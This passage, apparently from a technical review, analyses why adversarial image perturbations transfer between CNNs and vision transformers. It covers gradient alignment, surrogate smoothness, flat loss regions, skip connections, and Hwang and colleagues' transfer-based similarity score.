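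In tests of simple defences, smoothing an image or compressing it as a JPEG did little to restore plain ViTs' accuracy after an attack. Both methods remove mostly high-frequency detail, so coarser patterns must have been enough to fool these models. This fits the view that fine detail matters less to ViTs, but a perturbation spread over all frequencies would produce the same result.

SSM, which randomly changes an image's frequencies, fooled the benchmark ViT far more often than MI-FGSM did. DEM, which resizes the image, did almost as well as SSM, and DeCoWA, which bends it, did better, so SSM's result seems to be only weak support for the frequency account. A more direct test would split finished perturbations into frequency bands and measure which bands fool the other architecture.

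#### Alignment of the gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, name three factors: the size of the victim's gradient, how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. A simple case shows where the first two come from. Suppose the attacker limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε and follows the surrogate's gradient g_s. To a first approximation the victim's loss changes by

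$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|_2}=\epsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where g_v is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two. The change can never exceed ε‖g_v‖₂, the effect of a white-box step on the victim.

The cosine is the same whichever model the attacker uses as the surrogate. Poor alignment can weaken transfer between CNNs and ViTs, but in this approximation it affects both directions equally. (With sign steps the two directions can differ a little, because each sign is weighted by the size of the victim's gradient at that pixel value.) The asymmetry must therefore come mainly from the victim's sensitivity or from the surrogate's loss.

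In a 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on plain ViTs often fooled the BiTs, but images made on the BiTs fooled the same ViTs much less often. Common pre-training may have aligned the models' gradients, which would explain the high transfer rates from ViTs to BiTs. The low rates in the other direction then suggest that the BiTs were poor surrogates or that the ViTs were harder to fool.

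Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using classifiers from logistic regression to CNNs. Attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the victim's, and victims with smaller gradients were harder to attack. Their experiments didn't include ViTs, so the account explains the asymmetry only if the relevant gradients have the sizes it requires.

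#### A smooth surrogate

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. If the loss curves sharply, following the gradient for the full distance ε may lead to a point where the loss is high only because of quirks of the surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measure this curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue σ gives the strongest curvature, and a model with a small average σ counts as smooth.

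They combine smoothness with gradient similarity in a lower bound on the probability of transfer. Similarity S is the cosine from the last formula, and it enters the bound through

$$\sqrt{2-2S},$$

which is the distance between the two gradients after scaling each to length 1. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The bound uses the lowest similarity on any image, so a few photographs on which a CNN and a ViT disagree badly can make it nearly useless for predicting an average rate.

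On CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates on adversarial examples with different perturbation budgets. Small budgets improved transfer, but large ones made it worse. As the budget grew, the surrogate became smoother, but its gradients became less similar to those of normally trained victims. The gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity only when the budget was small.

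Common kinds of data augmentation hurt transfer, including blending two training images, pasting part of one into another, blanking out an area, and softening the labels. All reduced gradient similarity, and stronger augmentation generally reduced it more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a ViT's default training may therefore limit its usefulness as a surrogate. If so, changing the training recipe alone should improve transfer from a ViT to a CNN. In the other direction, attacks made on a smoother CNN should fool ViTs more often, which agrees with the success of slightly altered and robust CNN surrogates.

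#### Flat regions

MEF looks for a broad peak in the surrogate's loss instead of the highest one. Suppose the loss is 10 at a sharp peak and 7 at a broad one, and at a distance r it falls by 4r² from the sharp peak and by 0.5r² from the broad one. If the victim's loss has the same two peaks, each shifted by 1.5 units, it is 1 at the surrogate's sharp peak and 5.9 at the broad one. If a loss above 3 changes the label, only the adversarial example at the broad peak transfers.

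MEF was one of the stronger attacks on the benchmark ViT, so seeking flat regions seems to help across architectures. But this works only if the victim has similar peaks nearby. If the two models' losses were unrelated, a broad peak on one would not make a peak on the other more likely. Flatness therefore explains how an attacker can exploit a shared weakness, but not why a CNN and a ViT share one. It also predicts no asymmetry unless one kind of model tends to have broader peaks.

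#### Skip connections

SGM improves transfer from ResNets to ViTs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that attacks transfer because both models have skip connections. Yu and colleagues do give shared skip connections as a reason for the high transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

The paper that attributes transfer to shared skip connections reports results that count against this as a general explanation. PGD images from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, which has no skip connections, far more often than ViT-B/16, which has them throughout. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) also more than doubled the fooling rate on VGG-16, so it can work when the victim has no skip connections. SGM more likely helps by making the surrogate's gradient less specific to that model, as the smoothness account would predict.

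### Transfer rates as a measure of similarity

If similar models fool each other more easily, transfer rates can serve as a measure of how alike two architectures are. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, applied this to 69 ImageNet classifiers. For models A and B, they measured the transfer rates t_{A,B} and t_{B,A} in per cent and computed

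$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\max\left\{\epsilon_s,\;\frac{t_{A,B}+t_{B,A}}{2}\right\}.$$

The small constant ε_s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If each model's images always fool the other, the score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

Hwang and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 on 5,000 images. All the models had a clean accuracy between 79% and 83%. They left out models that used extra training data, unusual image sizes or distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Excluding distilled models matters for ViTs because a transformer that learned from a CNN could inherit some of its weaknesses.

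A regression model was trained to predict the similarity scores from how the networks differed in 13 design choices. The basic type of network, such as CNN or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, made little difference.

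They also sorted the models into ten clusters, which only partly matched the split between CNNs and transformers. ViT-S and DeiT were in the same cluster as ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, two networks that also begin by cutting the image into 16-pixel patches but don't use ordinary self-attention. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, was grouped with Swin-T, and both start with 4-pixel patches. Most ordinary ResNets formed a cluster of their own, but ViT-B with 32-pixel patches shared a cluster with several CNNs. How a model first processes the pixels may matter nearly as much to an attacker as whether it uses attention afterwards.

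On clean images, averaging two models' outputs reduced errors more when the models had a lower similarity score. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation was −0.32, so similarity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in error reduction.

#### What the score leaves out

Averaging the transfer rates in the two directions hides the asymmetry. A pair with rates of 5% and 45% gets the same score as a pair with 25% in both directions. Asymmetry also occurs between CNNs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that adversarial images made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception v2, but not the reverse. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were better surrogates than the other models for every attack tested. A high transfer rate from VGG to another network therefore partly reflects VGG's strength as a surrogate, not only the similarity between the two networks.

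The measured similarity between two models also depends on the attack. Hwang and colleagues found that scores computed with several other methods, including MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, correlated strongly with those from PGD, but much stronger attacks could still shrink the distances. In the 2026 benchmark, the logarithms of the success rates of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 and to the ViT differ by 1.58 with I-FGSM, but by only 0.09 with OPS. Measured with OPS, the stronger attack, the ViT is almost as similar to ResNet-50 as VGG-16 is. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers are still looking for consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

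#### Architecture or training

Hwang and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and changed how they trained it. The table gives average similarity scores, with transfer rates in brackets.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

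The average over all 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training. But the 69 models also differ in their starting weights, settings and, to some extent, training methods, so the 2.73 includes those effects. For ResNet-50, changing only the training method lowered the score by about 1.0, nearly two thirds of the 1.5-point drop to the overall average. For ViT-S, the share was just over half. If training varied as much among the 69 models as in this test, architecture might account for less than half of the drop. Training probably varied less among them, since the test included unusual methods such as self-supervision.

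To separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, researchers would have to train the same CNN and the same ViT on each of two datasets, with the same augmentation and supervision, and test all the pairings. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did part of this by matching the pre-training data within each pair, but they never paired models pre-trained on different data, and their perturbations were so small that almost no attacks transferred. These tests, run with perturbations of up to 16/255 and with both standard attacks and OPS, would show whether a ViT is more like a CNN trained on the same photographs than like another ViT trained on different ones.
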